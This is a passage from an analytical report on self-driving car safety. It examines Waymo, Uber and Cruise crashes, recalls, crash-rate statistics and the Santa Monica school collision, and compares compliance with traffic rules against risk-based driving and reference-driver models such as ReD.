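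Two later recalls concern hazards that road authorities had already marked. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because they might not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

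Five months later, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled 4,488 vehicles because its robotaxis had again entered closed freeway lanes. The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. California's DMV had barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways days earlier, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

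### Perception failures and gaps in the rules

Adding a rule helps only if the existing rules were inadequate. One test is whether a car that perceived everything correctly and followed every specific rule would still have caused harm.

The flooded road shows the clearest gap in the rules, or at least in the car's instructions. The car had detected the water, and driving slowly through it broke no speed limit. By contrast, a rule already prohibited entering the closed freeway lanes, so another rule would not have helped cars that failed to recognise that the lanes were closed.

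The Tempe crash involved both kinds of failure. If the software had classified Herzberg correctly throughout, it might have predicted her path and stopped the car. But failing to allow for crossings away from crosswalks and discarding her previous positions were design choices rather than sensor errors. No specific rule required the car to give way to her, so a check of its speed, lane and priority would have found nothing wrong before the collision.

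A stricter rule would not necessarily have revealed the problem either, because a formal compliance check is only as reliable as the perception system that supplies its facts. If Uber's software had checked the pedestrian formula from Mehdipour and colleagues' survey against its own classifications, it would have found no pedestrian on the road at any point, and so no duty to slow down.

A risk estimate can fail in the same way. At 2.5 seconds, the software classified the object as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so the estimated chance of a collision would have been low. The estimate would have been more useful if it had accounted for the software's uncertainty. If the classification changes from vehicle to unknown object and back several times in about a second, the software has not reliably identified the object, and that alone is a reason to slow down.

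In San Francisco, the dragging was mainly a perception failure, because the software had a suitable response to a frontal impact but failed to select it. Perception was only part of the cause of the first impact. The robotaxi lost track of the woman, but it had also detected her and the Nissan on converging paths and had no instruction to treat that as a danger.

### A new rule after every incident

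Defenders of rule-based design can reply that a rule can cover each of these hazards once someone has encountered it. Uber did roughly this after Tempe. It removed the one-second delay and changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when this would only soften the impact. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This was an easy test because the causes of the crash were already known, but the changes did address them.

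A company can also correct an entire fleet at once, whereas no safety campaign could change the behaviour of as many human drivers overnight. Waymo applied new restrictions to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the San Antonio incident.

Repeated corrections of this kind should remove common hazards quickly, but rare ones much more slowly. Suppose that hazard i occurs on average λᵢ times per mile, and that engineers fix each hazard perfectly after its first occurrence. The chance that hazard i has not yet occurred after M miles is $e^{-\lambda_i M}$, so the expected rate of incidents from hazards that nobody has fixed is

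$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i M}$$

In an invented example, 10 common hazards each occur once per million miles, and 10,000 rare ones each occur once per billion miles. Each group initially causes one incident per 100,000 miles. If engineers fix each hazard after it first occurs, then after 10 million miles they have almost certainly fixed all the common ones, but 99% of the rare ones remain, and the total incident rate has only halved. Even after a billion miles, about 37% of the rare hazards have yet to occur. Real fixes are imperfect, but any long list of rare hazards will behave similarly.

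The San Francisco crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Koopman reports that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They might therefore have left it off any list they wrote in advance. Combinations of circumstances are even harder to list, because just 50 circumstances, such as darkness, a thrown pedestrian or a map error, form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

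People in Tempe often crossed the road away from crosswalks, so the hazard was not rare and Uber could have identified it before anyone died. The NTSB criticised the company for failing to manage a risk that it should have anticipated. Waiting for incidents before adding rules can therefore delay fixes that are already available.

New rules can create hazards. Uber added a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary braking, and Cruise designed its pull-over manoeuvre to keep stationary cars out of traffic. Both measures were reasonable, but each made the car behave badly in a situation its designers had not considered.

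Engineers also have to decide how broad each new rule should be. After San Francisco, a narrow rule might require a car to stay still if it detects a person underneath. This would not have helped the woman, because the software did not detect that she was there. A broader rule might require the car to wait for remote confirmation after hitting anything that could be a person. This would have protected her, but it would also block traffic after some harmless bumps. A rule to wait after every contact would block traffic even more often. To choose between these rules, engineers have to estimate how often someone ends up under the car and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

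Waymo faced a similar choice over flooded roads. Its interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. It did not specify how much water a car may drive through. The company was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

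## Waymo's crash record: collisions in which the other party broke the rule

Waymo's records come closer than two crashes and a list of recalls to showing how often an automated car that follows the rules still ends up in a collision. This is because its robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles and NHTSA requires the company to report its crashes, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. The reports describe who ran into whom, and researchers have used them to judge which party contributed most, but they do not establish whether the Waymo car obeyed every rule beforehand.

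### The early records

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists every contact between Waymo's cars and anything else on the road around Phoenix. It covers 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Operators sometimes took over to prevent a crash, so counting only real contacts would have understated how often the software would crash on its own. The paper therefore also includes simulations of what the car would have done without each takeover and, where necessary, how other road users would have reacted. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, which the paper lists along with the 18 that actually happened.

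In nearly all of these 47 contacts, another road user broke a rule or made some other error. That was true of all eight of the most severe contacts, in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in eight of those the Waymo car was stopped.

*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, later covered Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars were involved in 20 contacts, nine of which caused no damage, and no injuries were reported. The Waymo car was stationary in 55% of the 20 contacts. In every contact between two vehicles, the other driver had broken a rule or driven dangerously.

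Waymo employees made these judgments about their own company's cars. Even when the other driver made an error, the Waymo car may have been able to avoid the crash, as Murray's case illustrates. But a stationary car can do little to avoid being hit, and such crashes made up much of the early record.

### 271 million miles

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the reduction was 95%. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, three of them serious or fatal, and that human drivers would have been in about 1,024, 58 of them serious or fatal.

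These figures include crashes regardless of fault. The main types of injury crash were as follows.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

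Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Each two-vehicle front-to-rear crash has one driver in front and one behind, so an average driver is in front about half the time. A car that never ran into anyone, but was hit from behind as often as any other car, would be in about 50% fewer of these crashes than an average driver. Waymo's cars were in 48% fewer. This rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars have almost stopped running into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers run into them about as often as into anyone else.

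### An outside count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read the reports that operators of automated vehicles had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and kept the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

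In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% below the human rate. The second reduction is larger than the estimate above suggests, but with so few crashes the margin of error runs from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it.

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the Waymo car was the main contributor to each of the 64 crashes. They answered yes for five, maybe for five and no for 54. Those 54 amount to about one reportable crash every 900,000 miles in which someone or something else was the main contributor. This is probably the best available estimate of how often a car that follows the rules still collides. It is approximate because a car can break a minor rule without being the main contributor, or be the main contributor while obeying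 every specific rule.

### Limits of the comparison

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate baseline because it reflects how people actually drive, but they add that beating it does not make a car "safe". A robotaxi could crash far less often than the average driver and still be worse than a sober, attentive one in a particular situation.

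Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) also reported that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if they drive no better, because there is nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Empty cars affect the 68% figure less because it counts crashes of all severities.

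Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for this when it counts all injuries, but not when it counts serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no suitable estimate for those. This omission probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS researchers made no such adjustment, and their screening relied on subjective readings of short, often partly redacted accounts.

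In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. The mileage figures come from Waymo, which publishes them voluntarily. Outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for companies that don't publish their mileage.

None of these limits seems large enough to explain the whole difference. Two groups using different methods found large reductions, and Waymo's cars do especially well at avoiding the crashes that a driver can most easily prevent.

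### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

Crash rates do not show how much a careful driver can do after someone else makes a mistake. Four Waymo researchers, including Scanlon and Kusano, tried to measure this by simulating real crashes for their 2022 paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*.

They distinguished the initiator, the road user whose surprising action starts a conflict, from the responder, who has to react to it. These roles are separate from legal fault. In *Jackson v Murray*, Jackson was the initiator and Murray the responder, and the Supreme Court held them equally responsible.

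The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 that had enough material, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers in each simulation with Waymo's software, which approached the scene as it normally would. They could not do this for every road user, and they excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 52 initiators and 39 responders from 72 crashes.

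When the software took the initiator's place, it avoided all 52 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, because it did not run a red light, leave its lane or otherwise start the conflict. This is a strong argument for following traffic rules and driving predictably.

The 39 responder cases had three outcomes:

- In 20, the software prevented the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early.
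- In 16, it had to brake at more than half the acceleration of gravity or swerve sharply. It avoided 12 of these crashes.
- In three, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and nothing it did could have helped.

For the 16 emergencies, Scanlon and colleagues compared the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time. NIEON takes over from Waymo's software at the start of the conflict, at the same speed and position. Its response time, based on data from real drivers, depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

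| Result in the 16 emergencies | NIEON | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |
| Estimated reduction in serious-injury risk | 84% | 93% |

An attentive responder could therefore have prevented most of these fatal crashes even after the conflict had begun. The researchers write, "Following rules of the road, alone, is insufficient for maximizing safety benefits."

The difference between Waymo and NIEON is much less certain because it is based on two crashes, both involving another vehicle turning left across the car's path. If Waymo and NIEON were equally good, both crashes would still favour Waymo a quarter of the time. Waymo also ran the comparison in its own simulator, on crashes from a single city. The sample includes only conflicts that ended in a death and excludes those in which an alert driver braked in time, so the share of all conflicts that such a driver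 could survive must be well above 62.5%.

NIEON takes its speed from Waymo's software, so comparing the two does not show whether that speed was sensible. In one case, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit, but Waymo's software, and therefore NIEON, approached at the limit. NIEON did not slow down before the impact, so its estimated injury risk was slightly higher than in the original fatal crash. Waymo used a newer reference model to estimate that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

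Waymo's software prevented 20 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre and 12 with one. In this sample, choosing a suitable speed early, as the general duty clauses require, therefore prevented more crashes than reacting quickly did.

Waymo's later record on real roads supports the view that responders can prevent many crashes. At junctions, its cars were in 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have been in 404. If the Waymo cars were the responders in all 15, and human drivers were the responders in half of the 404, Waymo's rate of responder crashes at junctions would be about 93% lower. Other people's mistakes account for many of Waymo's remaining crashes, but a careful car can still prevent most of the harm from some kinds of mistake.

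### School buses: broken rules and no collision

In the opposite case, a car breaks a clear rule and hits nobody. Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke school bus rules in Austin and Atlanta. In the Atlanta incident that led to the first federal investigation, a car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a school bus near children getting off, and continued past the bus's stop arm, according to NHTSA.

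Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between stopping for school buses and not holding up priority vehicles, a category that includes buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the road because the software classified them as blocking it. As with Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, a sensible instruction caused trouble in a situation it did not suit.

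Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company reported 12 citations and no collisions. It accepted that passing a stopped bus may be riskier than remaining stopped, but pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing.

After the correction, Waymo said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a 24 November email to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested after documenting 19 violations.

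NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

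On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

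Austin and Atlanta schools documented 25 of these violations. None led to a collision, but that does not show they were harmless, because 25 passes without a collision are statistically compatible with any risk up to about 11% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, but stopping is so little trouble that, as with Murray's minibus, even a tiny risk would justify it.

Violation counts measure how often a car breaks specific rules that legislators set in advance, usually because the prohibited conduct is dangerous on average. They would not include a car that had the right of way and failed to brake for someone who ran a red light. Crash counts measure how often harm occurred, which depends partly on luck and on what other people did. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act on the school bus violations.

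### Why crash rates come too late

Serious crashes are too rare for engineers to judge each software release by its crash rate. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At a rate of three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, cars driving that much would have about one every five months.

The faulty school-bus release was in wide use for about eight weeks. Suppose that a new release doubles the rate of serious crashes and stays on the road for that long, at 4 million miles a week. The expected number of serious crashes rises from 0.35 to 0.71. The chance of seeing none at all is

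$$e^{-0.35}\approx 0.70$$

with the old software and

$$e^{-0.71}\approx 0.49$$

with the new. About half the time, engineers would see a perfect record from software that was twice as dangerous.

Less serious crashes are more frequent. At the same mileage, Waymo's cars would be in between two and three injury crashes a week, so a doubling of that rate would probably show up within two months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase by the usual statistical standard, engineers would need about 800 crashes, which would take nearly six years. The total is also a poor measure of particular hazards, because nearly half of it consists of front-to-rear crashes. Injury crashes involving pedestrians occur only about once every ten weeks, so a release that doubled that rate could easily go unnoticed.

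A larger fleet would gather evidence faster, but it would also expose more people to a bad release in the meantime. Analysis adds further delay. Waymo published its figures for the period to June 2026 in late September, and the IIHS preprint appeared 18 months after the last crash it covered. Teoh and colleagues say their method of reading each report is unsustainable as fleets grow.

Violations and near misses show up much sooner than serious crashes. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus problem within weeks, without waiting for an injury, because they noticed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often. For hazards that no rule covers, they need another early measure, such as an estimate of risk, which researchers have also added to training rewards. Scanlon and colleagues say they used simulation because serious crashes are rare. Simulation can test a new release before it reaches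 the road, but only on conflicts that somebody has collected, and ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler supplied only 16 that called for an emergency manoeuvre.

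## Santa Monica, January 2026: a child struck by a car at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from a queue of ordinary cars, and no specific rule required the Waymo car to stop for them. In Austin, by contrast, Waymo's cars had driven past school buses whose signals required them to stop.

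The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which the agency released on 3 March and describes as preliminary. At about 8.30 am on a clear, dry Friday, the automated car dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane for the junction it had just left. The girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the next car in the queue, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a tall SUV.

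The Waymo car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) but hit the child near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The car stopped in its lane almost at once and, unlike the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, stayed there. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Police said the girl had crossed the street away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

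The official accounts describe the stopped vehicles differently. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which better matches the queue the NTSB described. The difference matters a little because a car double-parked outside a school is a clearer sign that someone is getting out than a car waiting at a stop sign.

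### The 15 mph zone

The car hit her where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside that zone, so nobody has established that the car obeyed every speed limit.

Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was "likely" over the lower limit moments before the crash. The article also reports that NTSB investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the agency's published account contains no finding on whether the car was speeding.

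The distances are consistent with the car either speeding up to 17 mph after leaving the 15 mph zone or already doing 17 mph inside it. If the car braked at 7 m/s² and slowed from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, it would have started braking about 3.6 metres before it reached the girl, and so 8.6 metres after leaving the zone. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph in that distance with a gentle acceleration of about 0.75 m/s². The Waymo car had just turned out of a junction, so it may well have been speeding up.

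NHTSA is examining whether the car kept to posted limits and probably has the answer. It asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before the contact, with the car's speed shown, which should cover the drive through the lower-limit zone. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The inquiry that Claims Journal reported in November concerns school buses, not this crash.

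### How much slower would have been slow enough

Five days after the crash, Waymo said in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. These two speeds allow a rough estimate of how slowly the car would have needed to approach to avoid hitting the child. This estimate is illustrative and does not come from Waymo or either agency.

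A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d loses a fixed amount from the square of its speed:

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2=v_{\text{approach}}^2-2ad$$

In squared miles per hour, the braking removed 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. A car that began with no more than this would have stopped, which means an approach speed of at most

$$\sqrt{253}\approx15.9\text{ mph}$$

So a car travelling just over 1 mph slower would have stopped as it reached her. This assumes the same constant braking from the same point on the road, and treats Waymo's rounded speeds as exact. A slower car would cover less ground before braking, so the threshold, the highest speed from which it could have stopped in time, would be slightly higher than this estimate. An impact speed below 6 mph would also raise the threshold. But if the car was really doing 16.5 mph when it braked, the threshold falls to 15.4 mph.

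All of these figures are above 15 mph. If the 15 mph zone had extended past the end of the queue, and the car had obeyed the limit, the same braking would have prevented the collision. The limit addressed the right danger, but the zone ended about 12 metres too soon. The fifth car in the queue was outside the zone, which did not make children any less likely to get out of it.

Driving more slowly could also have helped by delaying the car's arrival, as in *Jackson v Murray*. The girl came from the car's left and had almost crossed its path when the right side of its front hit her. If she had half a metre left to clear and was moving at 3 metres per second, she needed about a sixth of a second more. If the car had driven the previous 20 metres at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have arrived about a third of a second later, even without braking.

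The same arithmetic favours Waymo over a driver travelling at the 25 mph limit, who would have hit the girl at no less than 19 mph with the same braking. Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, similarly said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars, unlike many human drivers, follow the limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

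### What NHTSA is asking

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is mainly examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given, among other things, how close it was to the school at drop-off time and the presence of young pedestrians. NHTSA also noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

No specific rule settles that question. A speed limit applies regardless of what is happening on the road, so 17 mph complies with the 25 mph limit at drop-off time just as it does on an empty Sunday. California's basic speed law comes closer, but applying it requires deciding what speed was reasonable beside that queue, which is the question NHTSA is asking.

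NHTSA looks for safety defects in vehicles and does not enforce California's traffic code. Software that never exceeds the speed limit could still be defective if it fails to slow down where children are likely to run into the street.

The agency asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines which speed limit applies, and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. It also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. Those counts would help to estimate how often such crashes happen, since one minor injury in ten thousand passes is a much higher rate than one in ten million.

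There was good reason to expect children, because the car had just dropped someone off outside a school at half past eight. Slowing down would also have caused very little delay, since driving past 40 metres of queuing cars at 13 mph instead of 17 takes less than two seconds longer.

### The attentive driver who would have hit her at 14 mph

In the same post, Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the estimate is right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury.

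Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that avoiding crashes takes more than fast reactions. He thinks the robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before anyone runs out. A child appearing among stopped cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event. Waymo said the pedestrian emerged "suddenly" from behind an SUV, but Koopman cannot see how a pedestrian could do so any other way.

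Koopman makes the same criticism of Zoox, another robotaxi company, one of whose cars had hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox said contact was unavoidable. He replies that when someone has just parked on a busy shopping street, a careful driver might expect the door to open and slow down or move over. A collision may be physically unavoidable once a door or a child is in the way, but the driver could have prevented it a few seconds earlier.

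In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older drivers but much worse safety records. He also suggests that a careful driver might have taken a different route. That point is less persuasive, since the car's passenger apparently wanted to go to the school. Waymo could perhaps have dropped the passenger off round the corner, but some cars have to use the streets near schools.

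The car also does not fit Koopman's description of a robot that obliviously drives at the posted limit, because it was going well below 25 mph. It may have slowed as a precaution because of the queue, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car adapted to the situation, but he sees no reason to credit Waymo with anything it has not claimed. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

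Waymo's post did not name the model it used. Koopman assumes it works like NIEON, the always-attentive driver from the Chandler simulations, which enters each conflict at the speed Waymo's software chose. With such a model, the simulated human in Santa Monica would also have approached the girl at 17 mph, even if a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly.

Suppose the girl came into view when the car was 8.9 metres away. Suppose also that the automated car takes 0.7 seconds to respond, an attentive human takes 1 second, and both then brake at 7 m/s². These figures are invented, but they reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds.

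| Approach speed | Automated car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 23 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 15 mph | Hits her at 20 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | Hits her at 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

At any given approach speed, the automated car does at least as well as the human driver. A benchmark that gives both the same starting speed would therefore favour the automated car even if it had approached the queue at 25 mph and hit the girl at 23 mph. But a human who slows to 13 mph avoids her, while the automated car approaching at 17 mph does not. With these figures, slowing by 4 mph more than makes up for the human's slower reaction.

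Waymo's claim and Koopman's can therefore both be true. The car may have braked from 17 mph much better than a person could have, and a careful person might still have avoided the girl by approaching more slowly. Riggs's remark about human speeding suggests that many drivers would not have done so.

Koopman's standard is hard to convert into a specific speed. In this example, the automated car would hit a child who stepped out 4 metres ahead even at 13 mph, because it would cover that distance before it began to brake. At almost any speed, a child could step out too close for the car to stop. Choosing a speed therefore requires an estimate of how likely a child is to appear at each distance, and a decision about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid hitting one.

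### ReD, a more elaborate reference driver

In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) published a new benchmark called ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo says it models how a "careful and competent human driver" responds to traffic conflicts and, unlike many older models, can also show how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether. That ability would largely answer Koopman.

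Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how the model works. It applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. A driver, for instance, expects to make progress and not to crash. The simulation runs in steps of 0.2 seconds:

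1. The model receives only visual information about the other vehicle, namely how large it looks and how fast its image is growing. It cannot detect growth below a certain threshold, so it is slow to register that a distant car is braking.
2. It generates 75 possible paths for the other vehicle over the next six seconds. At first these favour normal behaviour, such as staying in lane or giving way. Once the other vehicle breaks a norm, the model gives more weight to any path that is physically possible.
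3. It scores its current plan against those paths. The difference between the best possible score and the plan's expected score is the surprise, ε.
4. Surprise accumulates from step to step until it reaches a threshold of 1, when the model discards its plan.
5. It then tries out 100 candidate plans for braking, accelerating and steering, refines them over ten rounds, and adopts the best one it finds.

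The accumulation in step 4 follows

$$E_t=E_{t-1}+\lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

where E is the accumulated surprise and λ sets how quickly it builds up. A conflict that develops quickly therefore produces a quicker response. In one simulation, the model followed another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds. When the car ahead braked hard, the model took 0.6 seconds to perceive it and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise. Moving a foot between the pedals took 0.2 more, making 1.4 seconds in all.

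The score penalises changes from the preferred speed, harsh braking or steering, leaving the lane or road, and collisions. It also penalises following so closely that the model could not stop if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, and it gives some credit to plans that would yield useful information. The model averages the score over all 75 paths, so the collision penalty works much like a measure of risk. The penalty is larger if a crash happens on more of the paths or at a higher speed.

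### What the researchers tested

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict, each involving one other vehicle.

In the first, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The researchers ran 896 simulations and compared the results with published data on human braking. The model's response times rose with the gap to the vehicle ahead, as people's do, and it braked harder in more urgent situations.

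In the second scenario, an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. The human data came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 drives for each of three angles of approach. When the other car came straight at them, most human drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs.

The third tested the model in a situation nobody had tuned it for, in which a car turns right at a junction into the path of a driver with a green light. In a Canadian simulator study, people avoided most collisions if the other car started from rest but often crashed if it arrived without slowing. The model did much the same, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is good evidence that the model captures how people react to other vehicles.

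It is not evidence about anticipation, because Schumann and colleagues used only the first of the three conflicts that each of the 52 people in the Canadian study faced. In the later conflicts, changes in response times and collision rates indicated that people were expecting trouble. Leaving these out was sensible for a study of natural reactions, but it excluded how people drove once they had learned to be careful at that junction.

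The model's preferred speed is also its speed at the start of the simulation, so if the tested version started on 24th Street at 17 mph, its preferred speed would be 17 mph. None of its 75 paths would represent a child behind the Suburban, because they are all possible paths of a visible vehicle. The researchers leave more complete ways of handling hidden road users to future work, along with the extra visual cues needed to detect a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side.

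Waymo's claim that the model can represent anticipation has some basis. Its penalty for following too closely is a simple form of anticipation, though it concerns a visible vehicle. The model also builds on *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, by Engström, Wei and colleagues, which simulated how drivers adapt when something blocks their view. ReD keeps the earlier model's information-seeking component, and Schumann and colleagues report that it affects driving where visibility is poor. But in the three comparisons with human drivers, removing this component significantly changed only response times behind a braking car. The framework may be able to slow down for a hidden child, but nobody has yet compared it with human drivers who do so.

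One of the paper's experiments removed the model's assumption that other drivers will follow the rules. At the junction, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision, but in ordinary traffic it became unrealistically cautious because it had to plan for everything other vehicles could physically do. German courts deal with the same problem through the principle of trust, with an exception for children. The unmodified model drops its assumption only after another vehicle has begun to violate it, and a child hidden behind an SUV gives no such warning.

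ReD's description as "careful, competent" also needs some qualification. The researchers adjusted 13 of its settings by hand to match how people in the studies behaved, including their crashes. When they let it consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate against the oncoming car fell from 82% to 52%. A car that outperforms ReD in that conflict has therefore beaten a realistic human driver, though a better reference driver was possible. The results are especially sensitive to λ and the collision penalty, so whoever sets these values strongly influences how good the reference driver is.

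Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers could extend the tests. To test whether a reference driver anticipates danger as a careful person does, they would need to record how fast careful drivers pass a queue outside a school on mornings when no child runs out. Crash and conflict data contain few such mornings because they mainly record incidents.

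## Safety and legality as separate tests in British, German and UN law

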